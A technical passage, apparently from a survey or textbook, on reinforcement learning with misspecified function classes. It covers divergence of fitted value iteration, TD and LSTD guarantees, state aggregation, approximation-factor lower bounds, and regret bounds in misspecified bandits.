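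The problem has one parameter and no noise, and the coverage coefficient C is at most 2 because each state makes up half of the data. But the class F is not Bellman complete, because the backup of any estimate has the same value in both states, and the only function in F with equal values in both states is zero.

Changing the fitting criterion doesn't necessarily help. If the learner minimizes the worst-case error of each fit instead of the squared error, each iteration multiplies the weight θ_k by 4γ/3, so the weight diverges for every γ above 3/4. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy add that similar examples exist with several actions per state, where the method can produce poor policies although the class contains the optimal values. They also mention an earlier example by Bertsekas in which the iteration converges, but to a function much worse than the best one in the class.

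### Two steps, two measures of error

The backup shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, and the projection never increases the root-mean-square error on the data. The two-state example, started at θ = 1 with γ = 0.95, shows how these two steps together can produce divergence. The true values are zero, so the estimates are also the errors.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error | Root-mean-square error |
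|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the backup | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| After the fit | 1.14 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.80 |

The backup reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.9 but increases the root-mean-square error, because the backup for state 1 uses the estimate in state 2, which has a larger error. The fit then reduces the root-mean-square error but increases the largest one. Bringing the estimate in state 1 closer to 1.9 requires raising θ, which raises the estimate in state 2 twice as fast. At the end of the round, the largest error and the root-mean-square error are both 14% larger than at the start.

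If the Bellman backup shrank the error and the fit did not enlarge it, both measured in the same norm, each round would shrink the error. Whether a round does so depends on how much weight each state gets in the fit. If state 1 has a fraction w of the total weight, each round multiplies θ by 2γ(2−w)/(4−3w). At γ = 0.95, this factor is below 1 only if w is less than about 18%, and this threshold goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

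An agent in this environment leaves state 1 after one step and never returns, so in the long run it visits only state 2. Fitting only state 2 means minimizing (2θ − 2γθ_k)², which gives θ_{k+1} = γθ_k, so the iteration converges for every γ. Weighting the states by discounted visits also makes it converge. If the agent starts in state 1 and γ = 0.95, state 1 has 5% of the weight and each round multiplies θ by 0.96.

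### Data from the policy under evaluation

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that this remedy works for any linear class and any fixed policy π, under mild technical conditions. The data must come from running π, so that each state counts in proportion to how often π visits it in the long run. They study temporal-difference learning, which makes a small correction to the weights after every transition instead of refitting the whole function.

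In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one. The square of a function's average over next states is at most the average of its square, so averaging over next states cannot increase the function's root-mean-square size. The backup T^π therefore multiplies root-mean-square distances by at most γ, and the projection does not increase them, so the iteration converges to a single function f̂.

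If F contains Q^π, then f̂ = Q^π. Otherwise, let g be the member of F closest to Q^π. The Pythagorean theorem splits the squared error of f̂ into the squared distance from Q^π to g and the squared distance from g to f̂. Since f̂ and g are the projections of T^π f̂ and T^π Q^π, the distance between them is at most γ times the error of f̂. Hence

‖f̂ − Q^π‖ ≤ ‖g − Q^π‖ / √(1−γ²),

where the distances are root-mean-square distances under the visits of π. At γ = 0.99 the approximation factor is about 7, compared with the 100 that the usual worst-case argument would give. Backing up over several steps lowers it further. The method TD(λ) averages over backups of all lengths, with more weight on long ones as λ grows from 0 to 1. Its approximation factor at γ = 0.99 is at most about 2.4 for λ = 0.9. At λ = 1 it is 1, because the learner is then doing ordinary regression on returns.

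The guarantee requires a linear class. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct a nonlinear class, which they describe as somewhat contrived, for which temporal-difference learning diverges even with data from π. The guarantee also covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy. Learning Q* requires a backup that uses the best action at the next state, which the policy that collects the data may rarely take.

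Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008; corrected version posted online in November 2026), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give a sufficient condition for Q-learning, the version of temporal-difference learning that uses this maximum, to converge. For every weight vector, the features of the greedy actions must be smaller than the features of the actions in the data, by a margin that increases with γ. If the features have the same length for all actions, the condition can hold only for γ below 1/√2, about 0.71. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro acknowledge that practical problems will rarely satisfy it.

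Melo and colleagues also study SARSA, which uses the action the agent takes next and updates the policy as the estimates change. It converges if the agent keeps exploring and its policy changes slowly enough with the weights. As exploration goes to zero, however, the policy approaches the greedy policy that the agent is meant to learn. The greedy policy can switch abruptly when two actions are nearly tied, so the second condition fails.

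### Classes that are constant on groups

State aggregation, in which all states in a group share one value (or one per action), is another way to remove the mismatch, and it also works for Q*. Least squares fits such a class by assigning each group the weighted average of its backed-up values. An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so the fit cannot increase the worst-case distance between two functions, however the data weight the states. The backup shrinks that distance by a factor of γ, so each round of backup and fitting does too.

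The two-state class lacks this property because its fit extrapolates. Both backed-up values were 1.9, yet the fitted estimate in state 2 was 2.28.

Aggregation therefore converges for any grouping and any data that reach every group. If Q* is constant on each group, aggregation converges to Q*, even if the class is far from Bellman complete. The backups of other functions in F may vary widely within a group, but because of the averaging, this variation does not prevent convergence.

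If Q* is not constant on groups, let ε_Q be the misspecification level. The values of Q* within a group can then differ by up to 2ε_Q, and the average over the group can be off by the same amount. Each round shrinks the old error by γ and adds at most 2ε_Q, which gives a limit of

‖f̂ − Q*‖ ≤ 2ε_Q / (1−γ).

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove this for state values, where the greedy policy loses at most 4γ/(1−γ)² times the misspecification level, and give examples that attain both bounds. With a misspecification of 0.005 and γ = 0.9, the values are off by at most 0.1 and the policy loses at most 1.8. They call the width of the margin "distressing" but expect that real problems will rarely come close to it. They tried the method on Tetris with two features, the height of the wall and the number of holes in it. Their discount factor was 0.9999, which makes the bound on the loss about 400 million times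 the misspecification level.

The real difficulty is to find good groups. A table over combinations of features grows exponentially with the number of features. The ideal grouping would put states with nearly equal optimal values together, but the learner doesn't know these values in advance. (Xie and Jiang later used groups defined by pairs of candidate value functions to run a tournament between candidates on a fixed dataset.)

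A less rigid version lets the groups overlap, so the estimate in each state is a weighted average of several group values, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Melo and colleagues trace this approach to work in the mid-1990s, including a 1995 report by Gordon on stable function approximation. These methods also update one group's value at a time instead of refitting all of them by least squares, which can extrapolate again when groups overlap.

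*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) extends the convergence result for groups to agents whose observations do not form a Markov process, if the long-run frequencies of the observations converge. In reviewing earlier work, however, Kara states that when linear features can represent Q*, Q-learning with those features learns it exactly, arguing that the projection then changes nothing. This confuses realizability with completeness. The projection leaves the backup of Q* unchanged, but in the two-state example it changes the backup of every other function in the class. Kara's list of convergent cases uses the stronger condition that costs and transitions are linear in the features.

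### Solving for the fixed point directly

For a fixed policy π and a linear class, the learner can skip the iteration. If fitted value iteration converges, the Bellman residual of the limit is uncorrelated with every feature on the data, since otherwise a different weight vector would fit the backup better. This condition is a system of d linear equations, Aθ = b, with

A = average of φ(s,a) (φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′))ᵀ and b = average of φ(s,a) r,

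where a′ is the action that π takes at s′. Least-squares temporal differences (LSTD) estimates A and b from data and solves the system. The double-sampling problem doesn't arise, because the equations multiply the residual by a feature rather than by itself.

If F contains Q^π, the weight vector of Q^π has zero residual everywhere, so it solves the system. If A is also invertible, this solution is unique, so LSTD finds Q^π given unlimited data, even if F is not complete and the data do not come from π. In the two-state example with equal weights, A = (5 − 6γ)/2 and b = 0. LSTD returns the correct weight of zero at every γ except 5/6, including γ = 0.95, where fitted value iteration diverges. At γ = 5/6, A is zero and any weight solves the system.

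*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that the system has a unique solution exactly when the features are linearly independent and the matrix that multiplies the weights in each round of fitted value iteration does not have 1 as an eigenvalue. It also notes that an earlier paper by Ghosh and Bellemare wrongly treated linear independence as sufficient. The two-state example at γ = 5/6 is a simple counterexample to that claim.

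Wu and colleagues also show that temporal-difference learning and fitted value iteration are both iterative ways of solving Aθ = b. Temporal-difference learning, averaged over the data, takes a small step and changes θ to θ − α(Aθ − b), where α is the learning rate. Fitted value iteration replaces α with the inverse of the average of φφᵀ. Deep Q-networks use an intermediate scheme, in which the learner takes a number of small steps toward a frozen backup, computed by a "target network", before updating that backup. (How often deep networks diverge in practice is an empirical question.)

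Taking more steps toward each backup does not always make the method more stable. If the feature of state 2 is −2 instead of 2, state 1 makes up 95% of the data, and γ = 0.95, fitted value iteration multiplies θ by about −1.4 in each round. The full refit overshoots, so θ alternates in sign and diverges. Temporal-difference learning with α = 0.1 takes a smaller step, which multiplies θ by about 0.72, and converges. With a single feature, temporal-difference learning with a small enough α converges whenever fitted value iteration does, but Wu and colleagues show that in general neither method's convergence implies the other's.

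LSTD can still do badly if F does not contain Q^π. In the earlier example with features 1 and 2 and equal weights, a reward of 0.1 in state 1 makes the true values 0.1 and 0. The best fit in the class has θ = 0.02 and a root-mean-square error of 0.063. LSTD returns θ = 0.1/(5 − 6γ). At γ = 0.95 this is −0.14, which gives estimates of −0.14 and −0.29 even though no reward is negative. The error is 4.2 times that of the best fit. At γ = 0.84, where A is close to zero, the estimates are −2.5 and −5, and the error is 63 times that of the best fit.

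### The best possible approximation factor

Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, ask whether a better algorithm could avoid such approximation factors. They consider a fixed policy, a linear class and unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the class or from information missing from the data. In ordinary regression with a linear class and unlimited data, the best possible approximation factor is 1.

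Their analysis of LSTD starts from an exact formula. Let v be the true value function and write it as the best fit θ̂·φ plus a remainder u, which is uncorrelated with the features on the data. Substituting this into the Bellman equation, multiplying by the features and averaging gives

θ̂ − θ_LSTD = γ A⁻¹ · average of φ(s) u(s′).

LSTD departs from the best fit only to the extent that the features of the current state are correlated with the part of the value function that the class misses at the next state.

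The approximation factor of LSTD is at most √(1 + (γκ/σ)²). Here κ is the largest factor by which averaging a function over next states and then projecting it onto F can increase its root-mean-square size. The other quantity, σ, is the smallest singular value of A after rescaling the features so that the average of φφᵀ is the identity matrix. When σ is near zero, the system is nearly unsolvable. In the two-state example at γ = 0.95, κ is 1.34 and σ is 0.14, so the bound is 9.2, while the actual factor is 4.2.

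The table gives the best factors any estimator can guarantee. Those involving κ, σ or A are accurate up to constants, and only when they are large. "Features only" means the learner sees a state's feature vector but can't distinguish states that share it.

| Data | Learner sees | Root-mean-square error on the data | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May miss some states | features only, or states | √(1 + (γκ/σ)²) | 1 + (1+γ)/(smallest singular value of A) |
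| Include every state | features only | √(1 + (γκ/σ)²) | 2/(1−γ) |
| Include every state | states | 1 | 1 |

The result in the last row is easy to prove, since a learner with unlimited data on every state can compute the true values exactly and then project them onto the class. For the other rows, Amortila and colleagues construct problems that no estimator can tell apart.

In one such pair of processes, two states share the feature 1, so the class contains only constant functions. In process X, state 1 gives reward 1 and leads to state 2, where the reward is always 0, so the values are 1 and 0. In process Y, every step gives reward 1 with probability p, so the value is p/(1−γ) in both states. If a fraction p of the data comes from state 1, the learner can't distinguish X from Y, because in both it sees only single transitions, a fraction p of which have reward 1. The class can represent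 the values of Y exactly, so any finite approximation factor requires the learner to output p/(1−γ).

With p = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, that answer is 5. If the process is really X, the best constant is 0.5, with a root-mean-square error of 0.5. The answer 5 has an error of 4.5, about 9 times as large. With p = 0.99 the factor is about 90, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1, because the best constant then has almost no error on the data. If we instead measure error by the larger of the two states' errors, the factor stays below 2/(1−γ) = 20, because the best constant is always off by 0.5 in one of the two states.

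One estimator achieves the factor 2/(1−γ) by treating each distinct feature vector as a state, estimating its average reward and transitions, and solving the resulting process. This is state aggregation, and the factor is the same as in the aggregation bound. The estimator can be far better than LSTD when A is nearly singular, but it needs data for every distinct feature vector, and there may be almost as many of these as there are states.

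If the data miss some states, even a learner that can tell all states apart may have no usable guarantee. For example, if the data contain only a state that always leads to an unseen one, the value of that state remains unknown, and κ is infinite. A singular A is a separate problem. In a construction with five states, two of them outside the data, the value functions consistent with the data form a plane, and the one-feature class is a line inside that plane. Infinitely many functions in the class are therefore consistent with the data, and no algorithm can tell which is the true value function. In such cases, the requirement that A be invertible reflects what the data can determine and is not specific to LSTD.

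These lower bounds are worst cases over problems with the same κ and σ, so a particular problem may be easier. They also don't apply if F is Bellman complete, or if the learner has a class that contains the visit ratios d^π/ν. With unlimited data from π itself, an approximation factor of 1 is possible, but Mou and colleagues showed in 2020 that LSTD's larger factor is the best possible when the sample is much smaller than the number of states. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, for offline policy learning with good coverage, the standard method does not achieve the best approximation factor, but a variant based on where the candidate functions disagree improves on it without more data.

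### How much data LSTD needs when the class is realizable

The factors above apply to unlimited data. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) studies finite data, only under exact realizability. It replaces the smallest singular value of A, which changes when the features are rescaled, with a coverage coefficient that rescaling does not affect.

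Let B be the matrix that best predicts the next feature vector from the current one on the data. Let m be the discounted average of the vectors obtained by repeatedly applying B to the average feature vector at the start of an episode. The new coefficient is mᵀΣ⁻¹m, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ on the data. It measures how well the data cover the features that the policy would visit if B were the true dynamics. For large samples, the error in the estimated return is proportional to the square root of the ratio of this coefficient to the sample size.

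The two-state example shows why the predicted dynamics can matter more than the real ones. With equal weights, the best linear prediction of the next feature is 1.2 times the current one, which is too low for state 1 and too high for state 2. Starting from state 1, the real features are 1, 2, 2, 2, … and the predicted ones are 1, 1.2, 1.44, …. At γ = 0.8, the discounted average is 1.8 for the real sequence and 5 for the predicted one. The coefficient is therefore 10, while the real features would give 1.3. Fitted value iteration in effect runs value iteration under the predicted dynamics, so it diverges when 1.2γ exceeds 1, because the predicted features then grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

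If F is Bellman complete for T^π, the prediction is exact and the coefficient reduces to the standard one for linear classes, which depends only on π's actual visits. For state aggregation, B describes the transitions between groups, and the coefficient compares the visits in that smaller process with the data.

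## The cost of a small approximation error

Fitted value iteration diverges because of how it combines backups and fitting, and other methods, such as LSTD, can avoid this divergence. The limit in this section applies to every method. Suppose a linear class with d features has a small misspecification level ε_Q and the learner has a generative model. In the worst case, finding a policy whose loss is only a few times ε_Q takes exponentially many samples. A learner with a modest number of samples has to accept a loss of about √d · ε_Q, even in problems with a single step.

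### One reward among a million actions

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of k actions and observes its reward, which we assume is free of noise. There is only one state, so Q* is the reward of each action. Each action a has a vector of d features, which we also write as a, and the class consists of the functions θ·a. Let ε be the misspecification level ε_Q, so that for some θ, θ·a is within ε of the reward of every action a.

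*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a hard instance. One of k actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. Without features, the learner has to try (k+1)/2 actions on average, because each zero rules out only one action. Now suppose each action has a feature vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors have an inner product between −ε and ε. If a* is the rewarded action's vector, the weight vector θ = a* gives an estimate of exactly 1 for that action and at most ε in absolute value for every other. The linear class therefore fits the rewards to within ε. But the same features would fit equally well if any other action had the reward, so they don't help the learner find it.

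At most d unit vectors in d dimensions can be exactly orthogonal to one another. If inner products up to ε are allowed, the number that fit can grow exponentially with d, since k vectors fit whenever d ≥ 8 ln k / ε². Du and colleagues' *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* introduced the proof, which uses random unit vectors. At this dimension, two such vectors have an inner product larger than ε with probability at most 1/k². There are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so with probability at least 1/2 no pair has an inner product above ε.

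For a million actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives d = 11,053, so there are about 90 times fewer features than actions. Although the class fits every reward to within 0.1, the learner still needs about 500,000 queries on average, as many as it would need without features.

The lower bound on the number of queries falls quickly as the learner accepts a larger error. Lattimore and colleagues show that, for some set of features, getting within δ > ε of the best reward takes at least ½ exp((d−1)ε²/(8δ²)) queries. With d = 5,000, this bound is about 36 billion queries for an error of 5ε and about 260 for 10ε. Once δ reaches √d · ε, the exponent is below 1/8 and the bound is no longer useful.

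### The same features on a tree

Du and colleagues assign these features to the binary tree in which a single leaf has the reward. Each state has its own vector p of length d/2, nearly orthogonal to the other states' vectors. The features for going left are p followed by d/2 zeros, and those for going right are d/2 zeros followed by p.

At each level, only one state-action pair lies on the path to the rewarded leaf. For any policy π, Q^π at that pair is the probability that π then reaches the reward, and Q^π is zero at every other pair on the level. If the weight vector is the pair's feature vector multiplied by this probability, the estimate is exact at that pair and within ε_Q of zero at the others. The class therefore fits Q^π to within ε_Q for every policy, including the optimal one.

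Any algorithm that returns a policy within 1/2 of optimal with probability 0.9 still needs a number of trajectories of order

min{ |S|, 2^H, exp(dε_Q²/16) }.

The last term reflects how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit into the feature space. With H = 20 and ε_Q = 0.1, the construction uses 22,182 features and the learner needs at least 472,000 trajectories. In general, the bound is exponential in H once ε_Q exceeds a constant times √(H/d). It holds with deterministic rewards and transitions, even if the learner knows every transition and can query any state.

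The same construction satisfies an approximate version of the linear MDP condition. Each state s′ below the root has exactly one state-action pair that leads to it. If ψ(s′) is the feature vector of that pair, then φ(s,a)·ψ(s′) is within ε_Q of P(s′ | s,a) for every s′. But the last level of the 20-level tree has 524,288 states, and the errors for a single state-action pair add up to about 2,000, while the probabilities add up to 1. Du and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms exist if the error summed over all next states is small.

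One objection is that nobody would choose random vectors as features. Du and colleagues instead conclude from the randomness that almost every feature extractor makes the tree hard. This is true of the tree because the position of the reward has no relation to anything else. In a problem where similar states have similar values, good features would reflect that similarity. The theorem shows that a small ε_Q alone is not enough for sample-efficient learning, but it doesn't rule out that such features help.

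### Choosing which actions to query

If the learner queries a few actions in the bandit problem and estimates the other rewards by least squares, the effect of errors in the queried rewards on the other estimates depends on which actions it queries. For example, suppose each action has a single feature with a value between 0 and 1. If the learner queries an action whose feature is 1, an error of ε in its reward changes the estimate of θ by ε and the other reward estimates by at most ε. If it queries an action whose feature is 0.01, the same error changes the estimate of θ by 100ε.

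Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing such queries. Give each action a weight ρ(a), with weights summing to 1, and let G be the sum of ρ(a) a aᵀ over all actions. The quantity bᵀG⁻¹b measures how sensitive the estimate for action b is to errors in the queried rewards. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, whatever the features are, the weights that minimize the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b make it equal to d. Some weights keep the largest value at or below 2d while using no more than about 4d log log d + 16 distinct actions.

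Lattimore and colleagues query only those actions, once each. Let μ_a = θ·a + Δ_a be the reward of action a, where Δ_a is at most ε in absolute value, and let the learner compute

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) μ_a a.

The part of μ_a that is linear in the features gives back θ exactly, so the error in θ̂ comes only from the Δ_a. For any action b, whether the learner queried it or not,

|b·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ ε Σ ρ(a) |bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε √( Σ ρ(a) (bᵀG⁻¹a)² ) = ε √( bᵀG⁻¹b ) ≤ ε √(2d).

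The second inequality holds because an average is never larger than the root-mean-square, and the equality follows from the definition of G. The best linear function has error at most ε, so every estimate is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward. The action with the highest estimate is therefore at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) worse than the best action.

For d = 11,053, the method queries at most about 99,000 of the million actions, and its error guarantee is about 299ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 30, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.0033. Hiding a single reward among a million actions at such a small ε would take about ten million features, which is more than the number of actions, so the hard instance does not exist for those values of ε.

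An example shows how the factor √d arises. Let d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and suppose the learner queries the 100 actions whose feature vectors have a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. It observes a reward of 0 each time and concludes that θ = 0. But θ could also have 0.1 in every position, since this θ predicts a reward of 0.1 for each queried action, which is within ε of the observed 0. An action whose features are all 0.1 would then have a reward of 100 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 1, which is √d · ε.

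For some features the amplification is much smaller. For each query budget, Lattimore and colleagues define λ as the largest value a linear function can reach on any action while staying between −1 and 1 on the queried actions, when the learner chooses its queries to make this value as small as possible. No learner with that budget can guarantee estimates within ε(1 + λ) of all rewards, but some learner can guarantee any accuracy worse than ε(1 + 2λ). For state aggregation, one query per group is enough to make λ = 1, so the error is at most about 3ε however many groups there are. The example with 100 features has λ = 10 if the learner queries only those 100 actions.

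### Why supervised learning avoids the factor

In supervised learning, a linear predictor fit to n examples from a distribution has average squared error of order d/n + ε² on that distribution. The number of features d multiplies only the term that shrinks with more data, not the approximation error. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the bandit learner must be right about the best action, not just accurate on average.

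In the problem with a million actions, for example, the function that is zero everywhere has an average squared error of only 10⁻⁶ if all actions are equally likely, but an agent that relies on it gets no reward.

### Policy iteration with a simulator

The design method extends to multi-step problems if the learner has a generative model and the class fits Q^π to within ε for every policy π. The learner computes a design over the features of all state-action pairs, which gives a core set of about 4d log log d pairs. In each round, it simulates the current policy many times from each core pair and averages the returns. It then estimates Q^π everywhere else by least squares and switches to the greedy policy for that estimate.

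With enough simulations, the averages are within 2ε of Q^π on the core set, and the design argument puts every estimate within ε(1 + 3√(2d)) of Q^π. The usual analysis of policy iteration then gives a final loss of order

ε√d / (1−γ)²,

from about d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Neither quantity depends on the number of states. The computation does, because finding the design requires going through the features of every state.

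The constants are large. With 100 features and γ = 0.9, the proof gives a loss of about 26,000ε. If no return exceeds 10, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require the class to fit every Q^π to within 0.00004, and the formula gives a sample size of about 6 · 10¹⁴. The tree shows that the factor √d is unavoidable here too, since its features fit Q^π for every policy. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor 1/(1−γ)² can't be improved either, but don't prove it.

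The simulated returns measure Q^π directly, so the factor √d enters once per fit and does not compound. In fitted value iteration, however, each fit can multiply the error in the previous estimate by √d, so with 100 features, five rounds could multiply an error by 100,000.

### Eluder dimension

For nonlinear classes, a common replacement for d is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. For a scale α, a state-action pair is α-dependent on a list of earlier pairs if every two functions in F whose squared differences on the list sum to at most α² also differ by at most α at the new pair. The data on the list then determine the value at the new pair to within α. The eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some α′ ≥ α, no pair is α′-dependent on the pairs before it. It bounds how often a learner can encounter a pair whose value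 its previous data do not help predict.

For linear functions with bounded weights and features, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/α). For any class, the eluder dimension never exceeds the number of possible inputs, as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) notes, and a table comes close to that limit. A small class can also have a large eluder dimension. If each of k functions is 1 at its own action and 0 at all others, the class has an eluder dimension of k−1, although its size in supervised learning is measured by log k. After as many as k−2 zeros, two functions that agree on all the data can still disagree about the next action.

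Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, use the eluder dimension to interpret the hard bandit problem. A linear class has a small eluder dimension, so if it fits all rewards closely enough, the agent can find the rewarded action efficiently. The problem becomes intractable only when the error is too large relative to the dimension.

Suppose the learner has observed n exact rewards and picks the function f in F with the smallest sum of squared errors. Some f₀ in F is within ε of every reward, so its squared errors on the data add up to at most nε², and the sum for f is no larger. By the triangle inequality, the squared differences between f and f₀ on the data add up to at most 4nε². The two functions therefore differ by at most 2√n · ε at any action that is dependent on the data at scale 2√n · ε. The learner can stop once every action is dependent on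 its data. This happens when n is proportional to the eluder dimension, so the error is proportional to the square root of that dimension.

The eluder dimension gives upper bounds on the data needed, but Li notes that these bounds are sometimes too loose to characterize a problem's difficulty. The dimension itself can also be hard to keep small. *Eluder dimension* (2026) uses the same nearly orthogonal vectors to prove a lower bound on the dimension for generalized linear models, which apply a fixed function to a linear score.

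### Small errors relative to the gap

An ε_Q below half the suboptimality gap ensures that some function in F has an optimal greedy policy, but finding that policy requires a much smaller ε_Q. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, also by Du and colleagues, proves that when transitions are deterministic, a learner can find an optimal policy with online access if

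ε_Q is at most of order gap / √(eluder dimension),

and that the number of trajectories it needs is then proportional to the eluder dimension. Only Q* has to be close to the class, whereas the simulator method needs this for every Q^π.

For a linear class, the algorithm works recursively. In each state, it checks whether the data collected so far cover each action's features well. If they do, it predicts the action's value by least squares. If not, it takes the action, runs the same procedure in the next state to find that state's optimal value, and adds the result to the data. When it has a value for every action, it takes the best one and continues to the end of the episode to measure the return.

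This last step keeps errors from accumulating. The learner uses its predictions only to choose actions, and passes back the return it measures. As long as the predictions are accurate to within half the gap, the chosen actions are optimal, so the measured returns are exactly the optimal values. The regression data are then exact, and the approximation error of F enters only once.

The proof requires a gap of at least 4ε_Q(√(2d log(16/gap²)) + 1), and the algorithm adds at most 2d log(16/gap²) entries to its data. With d = 100 features and a gap of 0.1, the algorithm collects at most 1,476 entries, and ε_Q must be below about 0.0006 for the proof to apply. That limit is about 80 times smaller than half the gap, which is 0.05.

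This condition is close to the best possible. The tree has a gap of 1, and no learner can solve it with polynomially many trajectories if ε_Q is much larger than 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The number of trajectories the algorithm needs does not depend on the number of actions. The algorithm still works with random rewards, but the number of trajectories is then polynomial in the eluder dimension and H, and grows as 1/gap². The approach does not carry over to random transitions, because the learner can no longer measure a state's optimal value by following a single path.

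### Regret in misspecified bandits

The results so far concern the number of samples a learner needs before it returns an answer. In many applications, the reward it collects while learning also matters. Regret is the reward the learner would have collected by acting optimally from the start, minus the reward it actually collected.

For bandits with noisy rewards and a fixed set of actions, Lattimore and colleagues analyze a method that works in phases. In each phase it computes a design over the remaining actions, estimates their rewards, and eliminates those that look clearly worse than the best. Over n rounds its regret is at most of order

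√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d · log n.

The first term comes from noise and becomes negligible per round as n grows. The agent may still lose about √d · ε in every round because of the second term. The algorithm doesn't need to know ε. A version of the hard instance shows that a per-round loss of this size is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. Over the first (k−1)/2 rounds, the average loss per round is at least ε√((d−1)/(8 ln k)), which is 10ε with a million actions and 11,053 features.

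When the available actions change from round to round, the usual algorithm is LinUCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated reward and picks the action with the highest total. Lattimore and colleagues show that a tiny approximation error can make it fail. In their example, rewards are approximately linear with parameter θ = (1/2, −1/2). In the first half of the rounds, only one action is available, and its features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The linear model gives these rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but errors of size ε change them to −ε/2 and ε/2. The agent therefore learns that θ is about (−1/2, 1/2), with both signs wrong. In the remaining rounds, it can choose between features (2, 1), worth 1/2, and (0, 0), worth 0. It estimates the first at about −1/2, so it chooses the second and loses 1/2 each round.

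This happens for any ε if the first half is long enough for the bonus to shrink. Enlarging the bonus to allow for errors of size ε brings the loss per round back to about √d · ε, but the agent must then know ε or an upper bound on it.

### Online learning with a small inherent Bellman error

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, extend these results to episodes of H steps with online access. They scale rewards so that no value exceeds 1 in size, and use a linear class with d_t features at step t. After K episodes, the regret of their algorithm, ELEANOR, is at most of order

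Σ d_t √K + Σ √d_t · ε_BE · K,

up to logarithmic factors, where the sums run over the H steps. The second term amounts to a loss of H√d · ε_BE per episode if every step has d features. This matches the telescoping bound for episodes, with an error of √d · ε_BE per fit. With ten steps, 100 features and ε_BE = 0.0005, it is 0.05 per episode.

The agent cannot choose its data according to a design, so it may have to predict values for features unlike any it has seen. After k episodes, a misspecified backup can change the prediction in a new direction by as much as √k · ε_BE, or 100ε_BE after 10,000 episodes. But trying that direction adds data that reduces the error, so the average error over the episodes is about √d · ε_BE.

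Zanette and colleagues could not use the exploration bonuses common in linear MDPs, because adding a bonus in each state makes the value function nonlinear, and ε_BE only limits how badly the class fits the backups of its own members. ELEANOR instead chooses the weights for all steps together, so that the predicted return from the start state is as high as the data allow. Nobody had an efficient way to solve this optimization problem when the paper appeared. They also prove a lower bound matching both terms of the regret, so no algorithm can do better for all such problems.

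Other results use the eluder dimension in place of d. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) uses bonuses, so it needs the class to nearly contain the backups of functions outside it as well. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the worst-case error with a bound on the average error under the distributions that policies visit.

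### When the factor disappears

Research since 2025 has mostly looked for conditions, such as smoothness, that reduce the loss from misspecification. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) studies classes of smooth functions in which a quantity called information gain plays the role of d. Earlier bounds on the loss per round included a factor of the square root of the information gain. For classes whose complexity is low on small parts of the domain, the paper removes this factor, up to logarithms, so the agent loses only about ε per round to misspecification.

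*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) lets the error at each action grow with the action's gap, which is how much worse it is than the best action. The linear function must then be accurate for near-optimal actions but can be far off for bad ones. This condition alone does not exclude the hard instance, where the linear function is exact at the rewarded action and off by at most 0.1 at actions that are worse by 1. An agent can therefore avoid a constant loss per round only if the allowed error is a small enough fraction of the gap, and in the worst case this fraction has to shrink as 1/√d.

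It also matters whether the learner knows the size of the error. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies learners that must find every action within a given distance of the best. If the learner has an upper bound on the misspecification, it can widen its confidence intervals by √d times that bound. Once the bound exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, the features no longer reduce the number of samples needed. The features also don't help a learner that knows the model is wrong but not by how much. The phased method for bandits runs without knowing the size of the error, but the agent then can't tell how far its final choice may be from the best.

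*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that is penalized for departing from a reference policy, as in fine-tuning language models with human feedback. The penalty is 1/η times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the paper's regret bound for bandits, misspecification adds only ηε² per round, with no factor for the dimension.

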